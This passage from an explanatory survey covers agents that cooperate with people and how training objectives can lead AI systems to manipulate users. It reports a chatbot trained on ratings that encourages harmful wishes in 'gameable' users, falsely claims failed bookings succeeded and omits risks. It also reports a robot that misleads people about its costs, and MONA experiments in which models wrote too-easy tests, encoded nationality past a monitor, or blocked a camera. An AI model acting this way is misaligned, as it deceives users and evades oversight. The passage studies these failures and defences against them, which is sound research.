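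Practice partners who vary only in skill and habits don't prepare an agent for a partner who wants something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a partner who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent spoiled this partner's soups by mixing onions with the tomatoes. All its practice partners had trained to maximise the game's score, so none had preferred tomatoes for their own sake. The paper therefore recommends practice partners with varied preferences, including ones that lower the score.

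### Generating new partners

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used latent strategies to create practice partners. Their encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, and their decoder can then play the game in the style those numbers describe. The researchers can generate partners whose styles fall between the recorded ones by drawing new numbers for every practice game. They can also centre the draws on real people's styles, which requires only a small amount of human data.

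They compared nine agents with 80 people recruited online. One kitchen, Counter Circuit, came from the 2019 study. The other was a new kitchen that also offered tomato soup. Besides fictitious co-play and an imitation model of people, the team used two populations designed for variety. The method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents that score badly with one another, so that each develops its own way of cooperating. The *maximum-entropy* method rewards a population for acting in varied ways. The average team scores were:

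| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, used directly | Counter Circuit, generated partners | Tomato kitchen, used directly | Tomato kitchen, generated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| Diverse conventions | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recordings of people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

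Generated partners raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of these gains were significant. The size of the overall improvement is less clear, because the paper reports that the best agent led the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table give leads of 20% and 9%. The 9% lead is not significant (p = 0.426).

The 2021 ranking also reversed, with the agent that practised with an imitation model of people outscoring the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues built their fictitious co-play population from 8 starting agents instead of 32, used a different learning algorithm, and tested people only in kitchens that require a lot of coordination. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Human data seem to help in some kitchens, but the two studies don't show that either source of partners is better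 in general.

The comparison also gives a likely example of an agent exploiting its simulated partner. In Counter Circuit, the agent that had practised with the imitation model eventually scored about as well with a held-out proxy as the agent that combined generated partners with human data. With real people, the first agent scored 54 and the second scored 91, a difference that testing only with the proxy would not have shown.

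Generated partners can't make up for a strategy missing from the data. In the tomato kitchen, the population trained with the method from the 2023 work on diverse conventions never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the partners generated from it. In that work's own test, with 25 people in a different kitchen, the method's agent was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

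### Planning with a predicted builder

The Overcooked agents know how the game awards points, but an assistant often has to work out what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a version of Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. When either of them places or removes a block, both earn a point if the change brings the house closer to the blueprint and lose one if it moves the house further from it.

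A model-free method learned to do almost nothing here, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Even its best version built only 7% of the house. That version earned reward only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could lead an assistant to prevent the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which kind of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then chooses an action with a *tree search*, which simulates sequences of actions and spends more time on promising ones. For each action, the search samples a likely human response, computes the resulting state, and averages the reward over the predicted blueprints. If a brick has a 70% chance of belonging in some spot, placing it there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40% it is worth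 −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait. The person's next action may also reveal more of the blueprint, so the search updates the predictions after each simulated response.

With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced from 200 to 158 the number of blocks the builder had to place or remove. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

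The quality of the simulated builder made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that built almost optimally predicted people's actions badly, and had nearly finished the house after ten minutes, when people had built 80%. The best imitation model predicted individual actions most accurately, but its errors accumulated and it had built only 41% at that point. A hybrid, which used the imitation model to guide a tree search, was slightly less accurate on individual actions but had built 75%. Hybrids of this kind also produced the best assistants when the researchers tested each assistant with all eight models, so the model that best predicted the next action was not the best practice partner.

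In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). When AssistanceZero built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

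The study shows that an assistant can train with a simulated builder and still help real ones. It doesn't show how much of this help depended on predicting the builder's next action, because the imitation assistant didn't plan. A better test of that would be a comparison with an assistant that predicted the blueprint and planned, but assumed that the person would do nothing.

### Simulated users for chat assistants

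Developers often train chat assistants on scores for the next reply alone, which can favour an immediate answer over a useful question. Suppose someone asks for help with an article. A quick draft might score 7 but lead, after several corrections, to a final article that scores 6. Asking who the readers are might score 3 but lead to an article that scores 9. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that would favour the question. It continues the conversation with a simulated user after each possible reply, and rewards the reply according to how well the conversation turns out.

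In a user study with 201 judges, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It raised interactivity ratings from language-model judges by 46.3%. These figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the automatic judges exaggerated. The human results are stronger evidence, because a simulated user and an automatic judge may miss the same problems.

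Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar way to train chat assistants, with one language model playing a person who has a task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. For programming, a set of tests that the simulated user can't see could replace the second model. The assistant would then gain nothing by convincing the user that faulty code works.

Simulated users may differ from real ones in ways that affect what the assistant learns. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a language model can describe a person's intentions plausibly but fail to keep the description consistent or revise it properly when new evidence arrives. Moghaddam and Alipour report that even leading models still fall far short of people in social reasoning. A simulated user with these weaknesses might forget a requirement or accept a misunderstanding that a real user would correct. It may also answer a tenth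 question as patiently as the first, so the assistant could learn to ask more questions than real users will tolerate.

A simulator that sounds human can still be bad for training if it rewards behaviour that real users dislike. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore focuses on how useful simulators are for building assistants. One way to check a simulator's usefulness is to test several assistants with both simulated and real users and compare the rankings. If the simulator gives a higher rating to an assistant that real users like less, further training on that simulator will probably make the assistant worse.

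### A test protocol

Testers should recruit people who supplied none of the training data and who resemble the agent's eventual users. They should also decide beforehand how many people to recruit. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16/d² people per group, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation therefore requires about 64 people per group. With 11 per group, as in the drone-coaching study, testers are likely to detect only differences of at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Testers also shouldn't treat one person's repeated games as independent observations. Liang and colleagues may have made this mistake, since they report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹³ from 80 people.

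The most important comparison is with an agent that has the same training and computing power but a human model that assumes people never change. If both agents do equally well, modelling adaptation has added nothing. Testers should also measure how well the person and the agent each do alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

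Testers can check whether an agent's advantage comes from influencing its partner by pairing the agents with a scripted partner that can't be influenced, as Hong, Levine and Dragan did. Testers should add a second scripted partner that changes tactics at preset times, whatever the agent does. An agent whose advantage comes only from adapting to its partner should keep that advantage with this second partner. If the advantage appears only with people, influence is more likely to be the explanation.

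People should return for several sessions over days or weeks, since a single session can't show whether a change lasts. Repeated sessions make it harder to compare agents, because what people learn from one agent may carry over to the next. People also improve simply through practice. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose from game to game, and about half of their participants described themselves as new to Overcooked.

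Laidlaw and colleagues controlled for practice with a *Latin square*, a set of orders in which each condition appears equally often in each position. This spreads the effect of practice evenly, but it doesn't remove the lasting effect of what a particular agent has taught. Suppose people score 50 on their own, a teaching agent permanently raises this to 60, and another agent has no effect. People who start with the teaching agent score 60 with both agents, while those who start with the other agent score 50 and then 60. If half the people follow each order, the teaching agent averages 60 and the other 55, so the measured difference is 5 points instead of the true 10. Testers who expect lasting changes should therefore give each group only one agent, as Carroll and colleagues did, although this requires more people.

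Testers should also report the task score separately from changes in the person. People can make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, so a good team score may hide a frustrating agent. In the fictitious co-play study, people made similar numbers of deliveries with two of the older agents but clearly preferred one of them (p = 0.003). To measure change, testers can assess people without the agent before the first session and after the last. They can test people's skill, ask what they think the agent will do in various situations, and see which options they choose on their own. A group that spends the same time practising alone shows how much people would have changed anyway.

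Finally, testers should bring people back after the agent has gone, perhaps a week later and again after a month. Mirsky and colleagues also argue for checking whether knowledge and skills persist after the assistance ends. Suppose drivers make room more often during a trial of firmly merging cars. If they return to their old habits as soon as the cars are gone, they may have been responding only to each merge as it happened. If they make room again when the cars return, even before a car starts to move over, they have learned something about those cars. If they now make room for every car, the agent has changed how they drive around people who took no part in the trial.

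## How a policy comes to manipulate the person it serves

The risk of manipulation arises when an agent's influence on people raises its score, rather than being an unrewarded side effect. In many products the user supplies that score by clicking, rating a reply or coming back the next day. An agent that can affect what the user believes or wants can then score higher either by giving her more of what she already wants or by changing her so that she is easier to satisfy. The learning algorithm compares only total scores, so it does not inherently favor the first way, and it can settle on the second without anyone intending deception.

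### A decision process in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced Alice and her assistant, describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. This version has a set Θ of possible cognitive states and a separate reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each cognitive state θ. Its transition function,

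T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. One action can therefore change both, and the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times.

Their main example is a user called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's judgement of each action depends on which state he is in:

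| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from a second example in the paper, about exercise, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the rewards that Bob gives at each step, much as a recommender might maximise total clicks. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories each time earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system should leave him alone. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, because the later rewards more than make up for the loss at the first step. Over 100 steps, the totals are 9,800 and 1,000.

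A planner can find this policy by working backwards. If Bob is already influenced, pushing him again is worth 100 with one step left and 200 with two steps left. At the start, a push loses 100 but makes the later 200 possible, for a total of 100. Doing nothing earns 10 now and 20 later, for a total of 30. The planner uses Bob's beliefs in this calculation the same way it would use a car's position to plan a merge.

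A model-free learner can reach the same policy without representing Bob's beliefs. It only has to try two or three pushes in a row a few times, because the later rewards raise its estimate of the first push's value. A learner that tried one push, lost 100 and never pushed again would not find the policy. The machine in Chasnov's third experiment also steered people to its own optimum without a model of them.

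Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two cognitive states, assuming that the change is permanent and nothing is random. If the agent's average reward per step is higher after changing her than it could ever be without changing her, then every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough. The agent gives up reward only once to change her, while the benefit lasts as long as the interaction does.

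The same thing can happen with preferences that seem harmless. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of Overcooked in which a cook comes to enjoy whatever she does. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and her liking for onions, θ, runs from 0 to 1. When she delivers an onion, she gets a bonus of θ, and θ then moves halfway to 1. When she delivers a plate, she gets 1 − θ, and θ then moves halfway to 0. A cook who starts out caring only about plates (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 1 per soup for delivering them. If the robot blocks the plates, she delivers onions instead. Her bonuses for the first soup are then 0, 0.5 and 0.75, a total of 1.25, and the total for each later soup approaches 3. A robot that maximises her reward as she feels it at each moment will therefore block the plates until her tastes change.

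To say that the robot influenced her, we need something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use the path her cognitive states would have taken if the agent had done nothing throughout. A policy π influences her if

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | do nothing),

where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it has this effect. The definition covers good and bad influence alike.

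### Whose judgement counts

It may seem that an engineer could avoid the problem by treating Bob's cognitive state as one more part of the state of the world. The reward would then be a single function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process again. But somebody still has to decide what that function returns when θ and θ′ disagree. The obvious choice is to use the person's judgement at the moment of each action, and that choice produced the total of 100 for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Other choices give other answers:

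| Whose judgement counts | Push three times | Do nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | +30 |
| Natural Bob throughout | −300 | +30 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | +300 | −300 |

A perfect model of how Bob changes would predict every number in this table and still not show which row to use.

Most readers will probably favour natural Bob because the system made the other Bob. The exercise example shows why an engineer can't turn this intuition into a general rule. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but once energised, she rates it at +100. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge her. A rule based only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. A designer could add facts, such as which beliefs are false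 or which habits are healthy, but choosing those facts means deciding whose judgement counts.

A gain of 100 at every step for influenced Bob would show that the system has done him a favour only if rewards can be added up over time and both versions of Bob use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. If influenced Bob's ratings should count for only a tenth as much, pushing three times gives a total reward of −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, and doing nothing is better. The system can't learn from Bob's clicks how much weight those ratings should get.

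### People who take a robot's actions at face value

An agent can also gain from how people interpret what it does. If you ask a robot to fetch two plates and it returns with one, you will probably conclude that it has trouble carrying two. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, work out how a robot should act if its planner accounts for this inference.

A person and a robot play a game in which they set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. At the end, each earns one point for every plate on the table. Whoever carries u plates in a round loses θu² points, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both values, while the person knows only her own.

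A robot that acts sincerely gains 1 − θ from carrying one plate and 2 − 4θ from carrying two. It should carry two if θ is below 1/3, and one if θ is between 1/3 and 1. With θ at 0.2, it carries two plates each round, and the person can leave the work to it.

Now suppose the robot's planner correctly predicts that the person will take the robot's actions as sincere. The robot brings one plate in the first round, and she infers that its θ lies between 1/3 and 1. If she initially considered all values equally likely, her average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. She carries two plates in the second round to help, while the robot carries none.

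| | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere robot | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot that brings one plate first | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. The robot said nothing false, but its planner chose the action because it would lead the person to a false belief.

Suspicion doesn't always protect the person. She could work out that a robot does better by bringing a single plate whenever 3 − θ > 4 − 8θ, or θ > 1/7. From one plate, she can then infer only that θ is between 1/7 and 1. Her average estimate is 4/7, which is still high enough for her to take over. She avoids being misled only if she already had good reason to think that carrying plates is easy for the robot. In a version of the game where she has that reason, the robot can't mislead a suspicious person and carries all four plates, but a trusting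 person still carries two.

The same kind of planning can also help both sides. In a simulation, a person and a robot had to move a table to a goal, and the robot began by pulling it the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot disliked effort more than they had assumed, and so pushed harder. This was true of the robot, so the person's estimate at first moved closer to the truth, and both did better than when the robot acted sincerely. But when the simulated person learned nothing from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than a sincere one.

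Losey and Sadigh then tested ten volunteers aged 18 to 29, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. Under the sincere strategy, it always pushed to keep the pendulum upright. Under the second strategy, it unbalanced the pendulum at the start of the task. The researchers based the second strategy on their model but designed it by hand instead of computing the actions from the model. Each person did five trials with each strategy, in a balanced order.

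People were active more of the time with the robot that unbalanced the pendulum (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed up less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05). On a seven-point scale, they agreed less that this robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright (3.45, compared with 5.60 for the sincere robot). They were about equally confident that they understood the two robots (5.05 and 5.45, p = 0.38). Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people, because keeping the pendulum upright was meant to be both robots' goal.

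The extra activity is weaker evidence for this than the survey, because people who see a pendulum falling will try to save it whatever they think the robot's objective is. The survey score is also ambiguous, since it combined a question about keeping the pendulum upright with one about whether the robot's objective differed from the person's own. The robot was also meant to get people more involved, so its objective did differ, and participants may have been partly right.

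Losey and Sadigh see a use for this effect in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. With their method, the robot signals that the patient should take over, without anybody programming or rewarding the signal. That is a good reason to let a robot plan for what people will infer, but less clearly a reason to let it mislead them, since a therapist could tell the patient that the robot will hold back.

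### Finding the users who can be gamed

A chatbot can learn much more about a person from what she writes than a robot can from how she carries plates. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users. In each round, these simulated users had conversations of one or two exchanges with the current version of the chatbot and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Training then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot, so the data were on-policy.

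| What the simulated user wanted | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Support for the harmful wish | To encourage it |
| To book a trip, when the booking tool was failing | Not hearing about an error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user's good mood after trying it | To leave out the risks |
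| An opinion on a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the method explored only by sampling the model's ordinary replies at random. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

Only the advice setting closely resembles Bob's case. There the chatbot changes what the user does, and her resulting mood affects how she rates the chatbot. Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the chatbot doesn't need to change what the user wants, because she can't see that the tool failed. A user tempted by drugs already wants approval, so the chatbot only has to give it. Training on ratings can therefore produce harmful replies even when nobody's preferences change, as long as people sometimes rate a bad reply highly.

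Not everyone with a personal problem rewards bad advice, so the researchers divided these users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly for supporting harmful wishes, and the others did not. Each conversation began with background about the user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else suitable advice. In one comparison, two users had almost identical stories and differed only in character, and the same model encouraged one and advised the other properly. The result also held when the background did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

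An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose good advice scores 0.8 with most users and 0.2 with gameable ones, while encouragement scores 0.1 with most users and 0.9 with gameable ones. The average ratings are then:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788;
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116;
- encouragement for gameable users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

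Telling the two groups of users apart raises the average reward by only 0.014, but a chatbot that can do it loses no reward from the larger group, which makes up 98% of users. Feedback from that group therefore doesn't override what the chatbot learns from the other 2%.

The harm is also hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, an inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, and its scores did not differ from those of the original model. Such tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

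The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers say that repeatedly deploying such a chatbot would be costly and might be unethical. They argue that the results matter if even a small share of real users give ratings like these, and they point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The experiment gives good evidence that a model will learn to identify gameable users if they exist and their messages give them away, but it can't show how many there are. The simulated gameable users may also have rewarded harmful replies more consistently than real people would, and real cues may be fainter than a background written to suggest gullibility.

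Deployed recommenders offer some evidence from real users, but it is hard to interpret. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, report that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings. We would expect this if the systems had learned that such content gets clicks, but also if angry posts spread because people share them, or if publishers write clickbait because it sells. Outside researchers can rarely test these explanations because the companies keep their models private. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm, it left out the trained weights, which an auditor would have needed most.

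### Four tests for manipulation

Whether any of these cases counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers still disagree about how to define manipulation even between people. Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation by AI systems using four properties.

A system has an *incentive* to influence somebody if doing so raises its reward in training. It may never act on the incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover how. A system without this incentive may still manipulate people by imitating manipulative text from the internet.

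A system has *intent*, in this sense, if it behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. It can have intent without being conscious, and its designers are still responsible for what it does. One way to test for intent is to change what the influence achieves and see whether the behaviour changes to match. For example, Sadigh's planner would stop moving over if drivers responded to a merging car by speeding up.

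*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the attempt persuasion if people are aware of it and agree to it, and coercion if they are aware of it but don't agree.

*Harm* usually means that the person would have been better off without the influence. Measuring it requires choosing an alternative for comparison. A recommender could be compared with random posts, chronological posts, a rival's recommender or no platform at all, and each comparison may give a different answer.

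The merging car, the teaching robot arm and the flattering chatbot differ on these properties:

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that moves over so that a driver will brake | Yes | Yes | Partial | Lost time, perhaps a fright |
| Arm that exaggerates its drift to teach a user | Yes | Yes | Yes | None that lasts, if the lesson works |
| Chatbot that flatters users for ratings | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Possibly severe |

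The driver can see the car coming and brakes for a good reason. Her judgement works normally, but the car has left her only one acceptable option, so "coercion" fits better than "manipulation". When the same kind of planner makes the car back up at an intersection, the driver gets to go first, and it would be odd to object. A car that edges over only to test whether she is paying attention comes closer to manipulation, because she responds to a merge that the car may not make.

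The teaching arm meets the tests of incentive and intent more clearly than the chatbot. Tian and colleagues included the user's false beliefs in its reward, and it plans how to change them. It is also covert, since the exaggeration works only if the user takes it for the arm's real behaviour. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, and by that standard the arm manipulates its users. It avoids that label only under a definition that requires harm. The case that it does no harm is fairly strong because an arm's drift has a true value, so testers can check whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. No such measurement could settle whether Alice should stop worrying about her diet.

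Intent is the difficult property to establish for the chatbot. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often planned to deceive her for her own good. This looks like intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The model had also never practised such reasoning in training, so what it wrote may only have been a rationalization of a learned habit. If so, a definition of manipulation that requires intent would exclude the chatbot, although the user would be no better off. A definition that doesn't require intent would be too broad, because it would also cover a system that did something manipulative once, by chance, while exploring.

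Covertness and harm are therefore the main ways to tell these cases apart, while incentives are more useful for prevention. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and a designer can look for these incentives before anyone has been harmed.

### Influence that people want

Almost any system that deals with people changes them somehow, so for most of these tasks an agent that never influenced anyone would be impossible to build, and often useless. Self-driving cars that always wait still change drivers' habits, and a recommender has to put something at the top of the page. Leaving influence out of the human model hides it from the designers without removing it.

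Some systems are meant to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on it. The same is true of the drone coach and the teaching arm. Good influence doesn't always work by argument. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking give most smokers no new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, mainly because people don't bother to change it. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, and others would say it still bypasses people's judgement.

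The strongest part of the case is that people can ask to be influenced. Someone who tells a recommender to get her interested in mathematics has agreed to a change in her own preferences. If the system succeeds, she gets the enjoyment she asked for. An agent that refused in order to protect her present tastes would override her judgement.

Consent to a goal doesn't cover every means of reaching it, though. A student who wants to learn mathematics hasn't agreed to be made anxious about failing. Earlier consent can also conflict with later consent, as when Alice asks her assistant to ignore her earlier instruction about junk food. If she has simply changed her mind, the assistant should probably do as she asks. If the assistant's soothing changed her mind, it partly caused the new request.

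## Restraining the agent's influence on the person

Alice's assistant received more reward when it soothed her because its designers rewarded it for her future satisfaction, which it could change. Designers decide whose satisfaction counts before training begins, so that decision is also their first chance to restrain an agent.

### Whose preferences to score by

In their 2024 work, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user may change:

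| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as they are at that step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied throughout | Locks in the starting preferences |
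| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step if the agent had done nothing | Can't credit the agent for improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the agent may not alter how they change | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows quick influence and makes the agent less capable |
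| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the agent may still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The final-reward objective gives an agent the most freedom. With Bob, the user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, even a single push is worthwhile, because Bob would rate the push at 100 after being pushed but would rate doing nothing at only 10 if left alone. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished replies.

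Scoring by initial preferences prevents the agent from changing the standard it is judged by, but it also locks in whatever preferences the person starts with. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he first uses the system, it shows him more of them at every step. If he loses interest by chance, it pushes him back toward them, even though he would now prefer to be left alone. Periodically refitting the reward function to his current preferences may not help, because if he still believes in them, he will ask for more.

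This objective can also move people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet, which the example scores at −10 per step. If the assistant evaluates its actions by his original ambition, it urges him to become a poet and to remain one.

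The last objective in the table avoids choosing between the different versions of a person. A policy π passes only if

(value of π according to θ) ≥ (value of doing nothing according to θ)

for every cognitive state θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Natural Bob rates conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so no policy that shows them to him passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system could also show him an article on checking sources, which natural Bob rates at 12 and influenced Bob at −50. Both prefer it to doing nothing, which they rate at 10 and −100, so the system may show it.

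Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples have only a few states and actions, so they show what influence an objective can permit but not how often it would occur in a real product.

### What a shorter horizon removes and what it leaves

A designer can also limit how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with a five-step horizon can't learn persuasion that takes ten steps, because training never credits the early steps with the eventual result. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for influence to make up any reward lost early on. Over three steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores better than leaving him alone, but over one or two steps it doesn't.

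A short planning horizon doesn't prevent quick influence. Sadigh's merging car makes a driver brake within its horizon of about a second, and a chatbot can flatter someone in a single reply. A short horizon can even create an incentive that a longer one would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary video earns a recommender 5 points per visit. A misleading headline earns 7 points once, but the disappointed user's later visits earn only 2 points each. The headline earns more over one visit (7 points to 5), but less over two (9 to 10) and over ten (25 to 50). According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

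A longer horizon corrects such a mistake only if the harm eventually lowers the score. If a user grows more hostile to her neighbours but clicks as often as before, a recommender scored on clicks loses nothing, however long its horizon.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Short-sighted agents are less useful because many good plans take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that keeps the short horizon but lets an overseer supply the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

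(reward now) + (expected later rewards).

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, maximises

(reward now) + (overseer's approval).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer can see how each step helps. The first push towards conspiracy theories reduces reward by 100 and earns reward only through Bob's later ratings, which no longer count, so a system trained this way would learn to push him only if the overseer approved.

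Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed the method to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They tested it in three settings, none with human participants. In the first, a language model earned reward for writing correct tests for a program and then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the new method, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs. Both versions used the same reward for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the choice of tests.

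In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with the new method was unaffected and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

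The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, but the fully short-sighted agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating.

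The protection depends on the overseer judging a step before seeing its results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model reached from each summary. The summarising model soon learned to convey nationality through its tone again. Similarly, if the "approval" for a chatbot's reply today depends on whether the user comes back tomorrow, the chatbot again has an incentive to change the user.

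The method also doesn't prevent an agent from earning undeserved approval in a single step, for example with a flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. If that overseer is also the user, the method doesn't protect her from this manipulation. It probably wouldn't prevent most of the harmful replies in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, since those conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. It also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and correct.

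### Charging a recommender for changing its users

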